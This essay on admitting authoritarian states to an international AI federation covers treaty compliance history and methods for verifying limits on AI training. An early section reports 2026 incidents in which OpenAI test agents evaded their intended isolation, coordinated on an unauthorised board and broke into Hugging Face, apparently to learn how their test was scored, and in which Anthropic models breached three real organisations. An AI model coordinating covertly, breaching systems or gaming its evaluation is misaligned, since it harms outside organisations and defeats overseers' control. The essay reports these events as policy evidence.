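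A group of allies could probably manage without dozens of states that have no advanced AI laboratories, at least while the allies dominate chipmaking. They would need China as a member, except on matters such as domestic surveillance.

### The breaches of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, examined the attack in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026). OpenAI had been running about 1,200 agents in a test of hacking ability and meant to keep them isolated from one another. But they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored.

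Later that month, another American company, Anthropic, also disclosed breaches. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that Anthropic's models had got into the systems of three real organisations because the company had set up its tests incorrectly.

Both companies are based in the United States, which passes all but the stricter regime tests. But good courts and fair elections don't ensure that a laboratory has isolated its agents properly. An exclusive federation would have admitted the country where these accidents began and would have needed strict rules for that country's laboratories as much as for any others.

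Hugging Face defended itself partly with GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more, which would make open models a single-best-effort contribution. A critic in the same Next Web article answers that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital can't do. If the critic is right, an attacker with a good open model only has to find the organisations slowest to defend themselves.

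Accidents in republics don't show that republics are more prone to them than other states. American companies run many of the most capable agents, so they would probably have many of the accidents even if they were as careful as everyone else. Accidents are also more likely to become public in a country with a free press and independent investigators, so a similar breach at a Chinese laboratory might have stayed secret.

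China concealed the SARS outbreak in 2002 and 2003, which gave the disease time to spread abroad. Barrett notes that this broke no international rule, because the health regulations of the time required states to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever. A state outside an AI federation would likewise be free not to report an accident in one of its AI laboratories.

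## Whether authoritarian states keep agreements, and how they can be checked

A member of an AI federation would have to report a serious accident, but its government could still hide it. Kant's first preliminary article deals with this kind of bad faith by banning secret reservations in peace treaties. He says that a ruler who signs only because he is too exhausted to keep fighting, and who plans to resume the quarrel later, has agreed only to a truce. The sixth article has a similar purpose. It bans treachery in war because enemies who have lost all confidence in each other's character can't make peace, so their war becomes one of extermination.

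Both articles suggest that a federation needs trustworthy members. Yet later in the essay, Kant argues that even "a nation of devils", in the best-known translation, could organise a state if they were able to think. He is answering people who think that only a nation of angels could keep up a republic. Each devil wants laws that protect him but is secretly inclined to exempt himself from them. A good constitution sets the devils' selfish aims against each other, so that in public they behave as if they had no such aims.

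Kant's argument about a nation of devils concerns individuals inside a state, where the police can arrest anyone who exempts himself from the law. His league of states has no police. If one member cheats, the others can stop complying too or act together against it, but only if they find out. A federation would therefore have to rely on detection for much of the deterrence that a state gets from punishment. If detection were good enough, members could deal with a government whose character they distrusted. Otherwise they would have to rely on its character, and how it rules at home might be useful evidence of that.

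### Whether leaders pay for broken promises

Democratic leaders can find it hard to break a promise. Journalists and opposition politicians look for embarrassing facts, courts may enforce a treaty as domestic law, and voters can remove the government. But elections can make a democracy a worse partner, because a new government may not want to keep the old one's agreements. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. In 2018 it abandoned a nuclear deal with Iran, although international inspectors were reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits.

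Leaving openly does less damage than cheating in secret, because the other members know it has happened. A member that secretly broke a limit on AI could pull ahead while the rest obeyed it. Still, a federation whose strongest member might leave after any election would have trouble persuading China to make large and lasting sacrifices.

Authoritarian leaders don't face that kind of election, but most still aren't free to do as they like. Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, argues that they usually depend on other powerful people who can remove them. Each of these people will move against the leader only if enough others will, and it is dangerous to ask the others if the leader controls the secret police. The Soviet officials who removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 could plan it safely because he didn't control the KGB, whereas a similar plot against Stalin would very likely have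 got them killed. Nearly all the top officials also kept their jobs after Khrushchev's removal, so they had little to lose from it.

If a leader would be punished at home for bluffing, foreigners should take the threat more seriously and respond with force less often. Weeks tested this on 1,582 disputes between 1946 and 1999 in which one state threatened or used force against another. Democracies met less resistance than non-democracies as a group, but the advantage largely disappeared when she separated the non-democracies by type. Single-party states met about as little resistance as democracies. Targets put up more resistance to new democracies and to personalist dictatorships, in which one man controls the security forces and senior appointments.

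Weeks's result is reassuring about China, a single-party state, only if the leader's colleagues could remove him. Xi Jinping abolished the limit on presidential terms in 2018 and has purged many of the country's top generals, which moves China towards the type of state whose threats were less credible. The result is also about threats, not promises. Party leaders who would punish a public bluff might welcome a secret breach that gave their country an advantage. Voters might welcome it too, and they can't punish a breach they never hear about.

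### Alliances, emissions and trade talks

Gaubatz (1996), in *Democratic states and commitment in international relations*, found that military alliances between democracies outlasted both mixed alliances and those between non-democracies. This counts against an old view that democracies make unreliable partners because public opinion changes. However, an alliance can last because its members still need it rather than because they are honest. NATO's long life, for example, owes a good deal to the Soviet threat.

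In a mixed federation, cooperation between democracies and autocracies matters most, and the evidence on it is discouraging. Leeds (1999), in *Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation*, used game theory to predict which pairs of states would cooperate, then checked the predictions against a large record of friendly and hostile acts between governments. Pairs of democracies and pairs of autocracies both cooperated more readily than mixed pairs. Leeds argues that domestic institutions affect how well leaders can commit themselves, bear the consequences of a failed policy and adjust when circumstances change.

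Leeds and Davis (1999), in *Beneath the Surface*, found that from 1953 to 1978 more democratic states behaved more cooperatively, especially towards each other, while non-democracies tended to treat democracies worse. Many democracies and communist states were on opposite sides of the Cold War in those years, so it is hard to know how much of the hostility came from their forms of government and how much from the rivalry.

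None of these studies compares what states promised with what they then did. Bättig and Bernauer (2009), in *National Institutions and Global Public Goods*, come closer. They studied 185 countries between 1990 and 2004. They scored each country's political commitment to limiting climate change from 0 to 1 and examined the score alongside its greenhouse gas emissions. Democracies promised more, but it was unclear whether democracy reduced emissions.

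Norway had a commitment score of 0.83, yet its emissions per person grew by 1.8 per cent a year. China scored 0.65, slightly above the United States at 0.63, but its emissions per person grew by 4.4 per cent a year, compared with 0.1 per cent in the United States. North Korea scored only 0.52, but its emissions per person fell by 4.6 per cent a year, mostly because its economy was collapsing. Bättig and Bernauer think the temptation to leave the work to others outweighed whatever democracy contributed. A republic that had promised to restrain its profitable AI companies would face much the same temptation.

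More recent work also points to incentives. Tarlea and Weiler (2025), in *What Drives International Cooperation?*, analysed 1,567 documents that members of the World Trade Organization submitted during the failed Doha trade talks, from 2000 to 2012. They counted two states as cooperating when they made a joint statement or supported each other on the record. Democracies were more cooperative only with countries they traded with heavily, whether those countries were democratic or authoritarian. Joint statements don't show whether states keep their agreements, but the finding suggests that a democracy's willingness to work with another state depends more on what its industries stand to gain than on how the other state governs itself.

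So democracies seem to be modestly better partners, mainly with one another. The difference is too small to predict whether a particular government would secretly train a forbidden system, and none of these studies was designed to measure that.

### Promises that cost nothing to keep

States choose which treaties to join, and they tend to join those they already mean to keep. Suppose 50 states sign a ban on training very large AI systems, and 48 of them cannot train one. If the other two both cheated, the treaty would have prevented nothing, but it would still look successful because 96 per cent of its members had complied.

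The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a milder form of this problem. Nearly every state belongs to it and very few members have built a bomb, but most never tried to. Their good record is weak evidence of how a government with both the means and the motive to cheat would behave, and China and the United States would have both under an AI treaty.

Differences in what states choose to sign can also distort comparisons between regimes. Democracies tend to write cautious alliance treaties with each other, promising to consult rather than to fight, and such promises are easier to keep. If dictators sign more carelessly, democracies will look more honest even where the treaty constrains neither. Cases in which a government badly wanted what it had promised to give up are therefore more informative here than average compliance rates.

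### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins as weapons. It does not provide for routine inspections. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and was one of the three governments that keep its official text. At about the same time, it greatly expanded its germ weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories whose stated purpose was to make civilian medicines. Its scientists worked on plague, anthrax and smallpox, and at its height it employed tens of thousands of people.

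In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the truth but couldn't prove it, and some Western scientists found the official story plausible. Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, gave the first detailed account of the organisation after defecting to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992, the year President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme had existed.

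Alibek later said he had believed that the Americans had a secret programme too, until he toured American sites in December 1991 and found none. The lack of inspections had therefore hidden the Soviet programme from its enemies and also helped people working in it to believe that they were only keeping up with the Americans.

A free press would have made all this much harder to hide, since the families in Sverdlovsk could have talked to reporters. But the same government behaved differently when other states could see what it was doing. After American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the treaty on missile defences, the Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation and agreed to take the radar down. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American inspectors watched Soviet crews destroy 1,846 missiles by 1991, while Biopreparat was still at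 work.

The inspections under the missile treaty ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of testing a banned missile from about 2008. Russia denied this, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. The inspections may have helped keep Moscow compliant while they lasted, but they can't fully explain its compliance. Mikhail Gorbachev had his own reasons for wanting the missiles gone, and a government accepts inspections more easily when it plans to comply.

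### Inspectors in North Korea

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, members without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors check the declarations using measurements, seals, cameras and visits, a system called "safeguards". For the first two decades, inspectors mostly visited sites that states had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq, a member in apparent good standing, had been trying to enrich uranium at undeclared sites. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives it wider access in the states that accept it.

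North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but didn't let inspectors begin work until 1992. It declared about 90 grams of plutonium and said it had separated this in a single operation. The inspectors' samples pointed to several operations, so North Korea had probably made more than it admitted. American satellite photographs also showed what looked like two hidden waste sites. When the IAEA asked to inspect them in February 1993, North Korea refused, and the following month it announced that it would leave the treaty.

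North Korea suspended its decision to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and in 1994 agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two new reactors. Inspectors confirmed that the reactor at Yongbyon stayed shut for eight years. Meanwhile, North Korea sought to build a bomb with enriched uranium instead. The deal collapsed in 2002 when the United States accused North Korea of doing so. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested its first bomb in October 2006.

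Safeguards exposed North Korea's false declaration within about a year, whereas Biopreparat stayed largely hidden for more than fifteen. But they couldn't force North Korea to open the two sites or stay in the treaty. Other governments had thirteen years of warning and never found an effective way to use them. In an AI federation, a state could train a forbidden system under cover of membership, then expel the inspectors and keep the system. With Chinese laboratories only months behind the frontier, the federation might get only months of warning.

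Democracies have broken the nuclear rules too. In 2004, South Korea told the IAEA that some of its scientists had enriched uranium four years earlier without declaring it, though the amount was far too small for a bomb. South Korea had recently accepted the Additional Protocol, which gave inspectors wider rights and would have made the experiment harder to hide. Until then, the government had not disclosed the experiment and the country's free press had missed it.

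### Finding the chips and checking their use

Inspectors need something physical to count, and for AI that would be chips. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say inspectors must check both that a state used its declared chips as it said and that it has no large undeclared collection elsewhere. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months.

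*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which presents a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a registry of who holds advanced AI chips. The few factories that make these chips would report new ones, and governments would have to find existing ones by searching sales records and using police and intelligence agencies. Nobody could keep more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly four times the 10²⁴ limit.

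A chip registry doesn't need informants, but it does need access to factories, including those of China's own chipmakers and the larger ones in Taiwan. Chinese buyers have already smuggled in American chips despite export controls. The limits on computing would also need frequent revision, because better methods let developers get more capability from the same amount of computing, so a fixed limit gradually permits more dangerous systems. Lowering the limit would bring many smaller collections of chips under inspection.

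Satellites can spot large data centres, including by their heat, and power use can help distinguish training a model from running one. These methods work even in a country without a free press. Similar monitoring has already worked in China, where air-measuring stations in South Korea and Japan helped scientists trace a rise in emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas that damages the ozone layer, to the east of the country. The emissions fell after the scientists published their evidence in 2018 and 2019. However, a state can hide AI training more easily than CFC-11, which drifts across borders, by putting a data centre underground or spreading the training over many small sites.

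Inspectors inside a data centre could count the chips, install cameras and, if they visited during construction, look for hidden rooms. Finding out what the chips had computed would be harder. North Korea's plutonium work left chemical traces that revealed it, but a finished training run leaves little evidence unless it was recorded at the time.

Baker and colleagues describe several ways of making such a record. Security features built into the chips could log the chips' activity. Separate devices could copy the data passing between chips, and sensors could measure the chips' power use. Inspectors would then re-run parts of the declared work on computers that both sides trusted, to see whether the results matched. Ideally, these computers would reveal only whether the state had complied, without exposing its models or code.

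### When employees are afraid to talk

Building a frontier system also takes many people, any of whom might reveal a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. They suggest a whistleblower programme with anonymous reporting, financial rewards and regular meetings with inspectors, so that a government couldn't easily cut its employees off from the inspectors. Inspectors could also interview staff, who might contradict each other even if they meant to lie.

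*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates both methods as highly feasible within a year. It calls for asylum for informants, interviews in neutral places, and reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance. Setting these up would take little new technology, but people might not use them. A Chinese engineer who told foreign inspectors about a secret project could be prosecuted for espionage, and might have relatives who couldn't leave. Tens of thousands of people worked for Biopreparat, yet no senior insider described it to the West for more than fifteen years.

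China could learn a good deal about American laboratories from newspapers, court filings and the complaints of former employees. The United States would learn much less about Chinese laboratories from such sources, so American negotiators would have a strong reason to insist on technical checks. China might see the same checks as intrusive and of little benefit to itself.

| Method | Depends on a free press or protected informants? | State of readiness |
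|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | No | Feasible for new chips, harder for those already sold |
| Satellite images and power monitoring | No | In use for other purposes, but a state can evade them |
| Data-centre inspections | No | Familiar from nuclear safeguards, but the host must agree |
| Security features on chips | No | Not ready to rely on |
| Network and power sensors | No | Not ready to rely on |
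| Staff interviews | Protected informants | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
| Whistleblower programmes | Protected informants | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Partly, since agencies also intercept messages | In use, with uncertain results |
| News reports and other public information | Largely a free press | In use, but weak in closed countries |

National intelligence agencies would uncover some violations that a free press would report in a democracy. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from its members' spy agencies. They think a smaller state might rely on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States. Kant would have disliked this. In the sixth article he objects to spies because they exploit other people's dishonour and because the habit of using them carries over from war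 into peace. His objection doesn't apply to inspections that a member has agreed to, since nobody is deceived.

### What wasn't ready

The methods that depend least on informants need the most development. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around both the on-chip features and the separate sensors until engineers make substantial progress. Precise checks might need a sensor or network device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions. Fewer would be enough if members accepted larger errors.

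Trust in suppliers is a harder problem. China would suspect that American chips sent information to the US government, and the United States would suspect that Chinese chips gave its inspectors false readings. Using sensors separate from the chips would help, because both sides could examine a simple sensor more thoroughly than a modern processor. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified, but many of the devices don't exist yet, and nobody has tested a complete system against a government trying to defeat it.

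Interviews and whistleblowers could fill part of the gap. They may become less useful if AI systems take over more of the work of building AI, because a secret project would then need fewer staff, leaving fewer people to interview or come forward.

How much it matters whether a state is open or closed depends on what the members have promised. They could easily check a ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models, since a release that nobody notices does little harm. A ban on very large new data centres would also be fairly easy to check. With the methods available in 2025 and 2026, it would be much harder to show that a state had trained nothing forbidden on its declared chips. A promise to report accidents inside laboratories would be harder still to check, and the difference between open and closed societies would matter most there.

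A reliable lie detector would make interviews far more useful and would work on employees in any kind of state. Baker and colleagues advise against developing one because governments could abuse it.

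## What membership does to authoritarian governments

An AI federation could strengthen its authoritarian members through lie detectors, but also by lending them respectability or teaching them methods of control. But many people who want to admit such states hope membership will make those governments less repressive.

One reason to hope that membership will encourage authoritarian governments to reform is close to Kant's early claim that reform at home has to wait for peace abroad. A government that fears invasion can call its critics traitors, but it loses that excuse once it is safe. Another reason is that signing a promise gives a government's critics something to quote. The usual example is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975.

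### Dissidents and the Helsinki Final Act

Thirty-five states signed the Helsinki Final Act, including the United States, the Soviet Union and every communist state in Europe except Albania. The Soviet government mainly wanted the West to accept Europe's post-war borders. In return, it agreed to principles that included respect for human rights.

Thomas (2001), in *The Helsinki Effect*, argues that the Helsinki Final Act gave opposition groups a common platform and so contributed directly to the fall of communism. Few people expected this in 1975. LeBlanc (2002), in a review also titled *The Helsinki Effect*, notes that the Final Act also banned intervention in a state's internal affairs, and that most observers thought this principle would take precedence over human rights if the two conflicted.

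Soviet newspapers printed the whole text of the Helsinki Final Act, so citizens could read what their government had promised. In May 1976, the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others formed the Moscow Helsinki Group, which documented violations and sent its reports to the governments that had signed. In January 1977, more than 200 Czechoslovaks published Charter 77, asking their government to obey the Final Act and two UN human rights covenants it had ratified. Because they demanded only what the state had already agreed to, it was awkward to call them revolutionaries. Western diplomats then raised individual cases at follow-up meetings, where the Soviet Union also wanted to discuss trade and security.

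Many of the dissidents went to prison. A Soviet court sentenced Orlov to seven years in a labour camp, and his group disbanded in 1982, when nearly all its members were in prison, in exile or abroad. The arrests also count against the idea that safety makes rulers gentler, because they began less than two years after the Soviet Union got what it wanted on borders.

Communist rule in Europe also ended for other reasons, including stagnating economies and Mikhail Gorbachev's decision in 1989 not to send in tanks. Romania signed the Final Act and remained extremely repressive until its dictator fell. Albania refused to sign, yet its communist government collapsed soon after the others. Thomas explains convincingly how the dissidents organised and why foreigners knew their names, but it is much harder to say how much this hastened the end of communist rule.

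Chinese dissidents have tried the same method. In 1998 China signed one of those UN covenants, the one on civil and political rights, though it has never ratified it. Ten years later, the writer Liu Xiaobo and about 300 others published Charter 08, which took Charter 77 as its model and mentioned China's signature. A court sentenced Liu to eleven years in prison. When he won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010, China froze relations for six years with Norway, whose parliament appoints the prize committee. Western complaints had some force in the 1970s because the Soviet Union wanted things from the West, whereas China was able to punish a Western country for a complaint that its government hadn't even made.

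An AI agreement might not give Chinese dissidents much to cite against their government. If it only limited the training of dangerous systems, they could use it to expose a forbidden training run but not to demand a free press.

### The company a state keeps

*Democracy from the Outside-In?* (2002), by the American political scientist Jon Pevehouse, found that membership in regional organisations was correlated with transitions to democracy between 1950 and 1992. His *Regional organizations, the transition to and the consolidation of democracy* (2009) explains how membership could contribute to these transitions. Pressure from other members can combine with opposition at home to make a regime loosen its control. Membership can also reassure powerful people who fear democracy. For example, a factory owner who expects an elected government to seize his factory may accept elections if his country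 belongs to an organisation that protects property.

What membership does to an authoritarian government depends on who the other members are. Pevehouse acknowledges in *Democracy from Above* that only some organisations are likely to promote democracy, and the best examples are those whose members are mostly democracies. A federation open to every state would have no clear democratic majority.

Some of the best cases also involve keeping a state out. Franco's Spain asked for a link with the European Community in 1962 but got only a limited trade agreement. Spain joined in 1986, after it had become a democracy. This supports a regime test, but only where the benefits of joining are large enough. Spanish businesses wanted full access to a rich market next door. The Chinese Communist Party seems very unlikely to hold free elections in return for a seat on an AI committee.

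*Stabilizing Authoritarian Rule* (Cottiero and Haggard, 2022) examines how authoritarian governments are affected by belonging to regional organisations with other autocracies. It covers 205 authoritarian governments in 103 countries between 1951 and 2010. For each country and year, it averages the democracy scores of the other members of the country's regional organisations, on a scale from 0 to 10. When that average was one standard deviation (1.87 points) lower, the country's own score was 0.07 points lower after one year than it would otherwise have been, 0.18 points lower after three years and 0.31 points lower after five.

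These are small changes on a ten-point scale, and the one-year result is only weakly significant. Cottiero and Haggard tried to account for the likelihood that determined autocrats choose to join organisations with other autocrats, but no statistical correction can do this perfectly. The result didn't hold when they gave richer members more weight. It also didn't apply to democracies, which suggests that republics wouldn't become less democratic by joining a mixed federation. Sharing more organisations with Russia was associated with lower scores, but sharing more with China was associated with slightly higher ones. The data end before Xi Jinping took power, so they are weak evidence about China today.

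Cottiero and Haggard also found that members had committed to police cooperation in 83 per cent of 29 of the most autocratic organisations, compared with 54 per cent of a wider sample. Some organisations go further. When protesters in Bahrain demanded reform in 2011, the Gulf Cooperation Council, a group of Arab monarchies, sent Saudi-led troops. It also promised Bahrain and Oman at least $10 billion each for housing and infrastructure.

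Debre (2025), in *Five Questions on How Dictators' Clubs are Defending Autocracy*, reports a much larger effect on regime survival. Her research covers about 120 autocratic regimes and 70 regional organisations since the Second World War. She finds that membership of a highly autocratic organisation makes a regime more than six times as likely to survive. Membership protects regimes against protesters and opposition parties but not against coups. The Southern African Development Community helped keep Robert Mugabe in power after Zimbabwe's fraudulent election of 2008, but did nothing when his own army removed him in 2017.

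That case matters for a mixed federation because the Community's members included democracies such as South Africa and Botswana. The Community still blocked publication of independent reports on the election, and it dismantled its human rights court after the court ruled against Mugabe's government. Debre attributes this to old friendships between ruling parties, decisions by consensus and a strong norm of non-interference. Kant's league would also decide by consensus and have a strong norm of non-interference.

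An AI federation that kept to inspections and limits on training would have less to offer a struggling dictator than these organisations do, because it would have no troops or election observers to send. Cottiero and Haggard left narrow technical bodies out of their study because they thought such bodies unlikely to have the same effects. But the federation could still make its members look respectable. According to *Understanding Authoritarian Regionalism*, autocrats' organisations look reputable partly because they adopt a standard programme of economic integration. Preventing AI disasters is at least as reputable a purpose as economic integration.

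### Why torturers sign the torture convention

A government may also gain from signing a promise it doesn't intend to keep. Vreeland (2008), in *Political Institutions and Human Rights*, examined which dictatorships joined the UN Convention Against Torture between 1985 and 1996. On one of his two measures of torture, no dictatorship without torture ratified the convention. Each year, 3.4 per cent of those with occasional torture ratified it, as did 5.8 per cent of those with frequent torture.

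Vreeland explains this by looking at opposition parties. In a dictatorship that bans them, people may be too frightened to resist, so the government tortures less often and nobody can press for concessions. Where a dictator allows some parties, more people oppose him, some go further than he will tolerate, and torture increases. The parties can also press him for concessions, and joining the convention is a small one. Augusto Pinochet signed it in 1987, the year he legalised parties in Chile, and ratified it a year later.

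Hollyer and Rosendorff (2011), in *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?*, propose that a dictator signs the convention and then openly violates it to show opponents how much he will risk to stay in power. They find that in countries that sign, opposition activity falls and the regime is less likely to collapse. Thomas describes almost the reverse in the case of Helsinki, where a broken promise encouraged the opposition.

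China doesn't fit Vreeland's pattern, since it is a one-party state and ratified the convention in 1988. But it opted out of investigations by the convention's committee, as the convention allows. Vreeland notes that the committee can hear complaints from other governments or individuals only if the accused state has accepted those procedures, and few dictatorships have. An AI agreement with optional inspections would likewise attract states that sign but refuse to be inspected.

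### Tools that work for any government

Inspectors and secret police want to know many of the same things, such as who has powerful computers and what they run on them. A registry of chips would show a government which companies and universities could run a model outside its control. Scher and colleagues propose police searches for unregistered chips. In a country without independent courts, the police could also use these searches as an excuse to raid any business that had annoyed the ruling party.

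How dangerous inspection is for citizens depends on what the inspectors measure. Power meters at a data centre reveal almost nothing about individuals, whereas a device that recorded people's questions to a chatbot would reveal a great deal about their health and politics. An agreement that limited only training would therefore be much safer for citizens than one that also allowed monitoring of how people use models.

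The Chinese government wouldn't gain much from the federation's tools because it has plenty of its own. It already makes companies register many of their algorithms and requires chatbots that serve the public to uphold "core socialist values". Membership could do far more to strengthen a poorer autocracy that can't yet watch its people so closely if the federation gave its officials equipment and training, though critics worry most about China.

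Safety research has a similar double use. Developers train models to refuse to help anyone build a biological weapon, and Chinese developers can use much the same training to stop a model discussing the Tiananmen Square massacre. More reliable training would serve both purposes, and could also make rulers less dependent on people who might disobey them. In October 1989, the security forces in Leipzig faced about 70,000 demonstrators and didn't open fire. A dictator whose AI systems always obeyed would have less reason to worry about his forces holding back. Current systems are unreliable, which gives him some reason not to trust them.

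If the federation kept safety methods from Chinese laboratories, those laboratories would be more likely to lose control of a system, which could harm people everywhere. Researchers also publish much of this work openly, so sharing it through the federation would often only speed up its spread. As a reasonable compromise, members could share tests for dangerous capabilities and ways of containing a system during training, which don't help a censor much, and be more careful with methods for controlling what a model says. The two kinds of method overlap, though, so members would have to argue over particular cases.

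### Digital sovereignty

Since at least 2010, the Chinese government has argued that each state has the right to govern the internet within its borders. Xi made respect for "cyber sovereignty" a central theme of a speech in Wuzhen in 2015, and China's Cybersecurity Law of 2017 lists it among the things the law protects. In practice, the doctrine means that a government may decide what its people can read online and where companies store their data, and that other governments shouldn't object. Europeans also talk about "digital sovereignty", but they usually mean relying less on American technology companies.

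China has applied the doctrine to AI. Its Global AI Governance Initiative opposes using AI to intervene in other countries' internal affairs or disturb their social order. That wording covers foreign disinformation campaigns, which few people would defend, but a government could also use it against a foreign chatbot that truthfully answered questions about Xinjiang.

If a federation adopted this language, a member that used AI to track a minority could tell its critics that they had already agreed the tracking was an internal matter. Kant's ban on forcible interference doesn't rule out such criticism, since a public complaint isn't force.

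China could also influence the rules from inside. Debre notes that it has used its position on the UN Human Rights Council to promote other interpretations of rights and weaken monitoring. She and a colleague are now studying whether regional organisations with mixed membership spread ideas of digital sovereignty to new democracies.

### Governments that stay outside

China built its surveillance system without help from an AI federation, and would keep that system if the federation excluded China. The harm from membership is therefore only the harm it would add to what the system already does.

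Exclusion has a poor record of improving governments. The United States has embargoed Cuba since 1962, and North Korea is even more isolated, yet both regimes have survived and blame foreign enemies for their people's hardships. Engagement has disappointed its supporters too. When China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, many Western politicians expected trade to make it freer. It became much richer, but under Xi Jinping it has become more repressive.

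Exclusion can also deprive ordinary people of a legal remedy. After the Council of Europe expelled Russia, Russians could no longer bring complaints about new abuses to the European Court of Human Rights. The court hadn't stopped Russia's decline, but many individuals had won compensation there. Debre advises democracies to stay in organisations that autocrats are trying to influence, because otherwise there may be nobody left to object when a government misuses the language of human rights.

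The hope of reforming China and the fear of strengthening its rulers are therefore both weak grounds for deciding whether to admit it to an AI federation. The terms of membership probably matter more.

### Terms that would limit the harm

The most useful term would be a ban on handing monitoring tools to the host government. Inspectors would own and operate the equipment and take it away when they finished. The host could examine the devices but wouldn't receive readings about private users' activity. A capable government might still copy the design, so the federation should prefer devices of little use to the police, such as power meters.

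The federation should also stay out of police work. Otherwise a government could describe an engineer who had fled abroad as a threat to AI security and ask other members to send him back. Debre reports that China has used the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security body it helped to found, to pursue Uyghurs and other dissidents across borders. An AI agreement could rule out extradition and shared lists of suspects, and require inspectors to withhold their informants' names from every government.

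To avoid endorsing repression, the agreement could state that complying with its limits on AI training does not imply approval of how a member uses AI at home. A non-interference clause could cover only force and threats, so that members could still criticise each other and existing human rights treaties would still apply. Rulers could still use membership to look legitimate to their own citizens, because their newspapers would print photographs of them at summits without mentioning the disclaimer.

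Publishing the agreement and the inspectors' main findings in every member's languages would give domestic critics something to quote, as the Helsinki Final Act did. China would probably resist that more than a ban on transferring tools, which would require it to give up little. It might even accept a general clause on human rights, and then treat it much as other governments have treated the torture convention. If negotiators had to choose between that clause and the ban on transferring tools, the ban would do more good, because the federation could enforce it by withholding its own equipment.

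## Starting with like-minded states and growing outward

Governments that already trust each other could agree on terms like these fairly quickly, but talks that included China from the start might take years. A few states could therefore found the federation and admit others later. Kant described something similar, a federation forming around one powerful republic, though he said little about what its neighbours would gain by joining, other than greater security.

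### How a small group could grow

The founders would first agree on rules, such as safety tests that a frontier system must pass before its release. They would also give each other benefits that outsiders couldn't easily get, such as advanced chips, the best models, a large market or help against cyberattacks. Every other government would weigh those benefits against the burden of obeying the rules. Each new member would add to the benefits, which would give the remaining governments more reason to join.

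A small difference in the number of founders can decide whether the federation grows. Suppose that joining is worth one point for every state already in the group, and that the burden of obeying the rules is 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 15, 20 and 40 points for eight outsiders. Each joins if the benefit at least equals the burden. With ten founders, joining is worth 10 points, so the first two outsiders join. It is then worth 12 points, which brings in two more, and the group grows to 16 members. With eight founders, joining would be worth only 8 points, so no outsider would join.

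Even in the successful case, two states stay outside. The founders could attract the one with a burden of 20 by offering it extra chips worth 4 points, or by making staying outside 4 points worse. The one with a burden of 40 is much harder to attract, though its membership would reduce the danger most. For AI, that state would be China, because the rules would restrict its own laboratories and it makes some of its own chips.

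The advantages of membership must be things members can withhold. They can refuse to sell chips, but they can't stop outsiders from benefiting when the risk of a catastrophe falls. Models are somewhere in between, because an American company can refuse foreign customers access to its closed models, but anyone can download the open-weight models of its Chinese competitors. ChinaTechNews' *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen models passed three billion downloads in six months. A government that only wants a decent model has little reason to accept a long list of rules in return for an American one.

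### The concert of democracies

The American scholars John Ikenberry and Anne-Marie Slaughter proposed a group of this kind for world politics in general in *Forging a World of Liberty Under Law* (2006). They wanted to reform the United Nations and also create a "Concert of Democracies" that could act if reform failed. Its members would promise not to use force against each other, to hold regular, free multiparty elections, and to guarantee civil and political rights that independent courts could enforce. If the Security Council was deadlocked, a large majority of the members could authorise military action.

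States would join the concert by making these promises rather than by passing an assessment, but the other members would still have to decide whether to believe them, because a government that had packed its courts could make the same promises.

Senator John McCain took up the idea as a "League of Democracies" while running for president. Thomas Carothers, an American expert on democracy promotion, criticised it in *Is a League of Democracies a Good Idea?* (2008). He thought its supporters wrongly assumed that democracies share enough interests to work together on most global problems. France and Germany had opposed the American invasion of Iraq only five years earlier. After that war, he argued, many governments would suspect the United States of using the league to get around the UN. The United States would also need help from non-democracies on many problems, so he recommended choosing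 different partners for different problems.

His first objection is weaker against a group that deals only with AI, since its members wouldn't have to agree about Iraq. But the advice to choose partners by problem still counts against selecting members by regime type, because China is the most important partner on frontier AI after the United States.

### Amodei's entente and his later coalition

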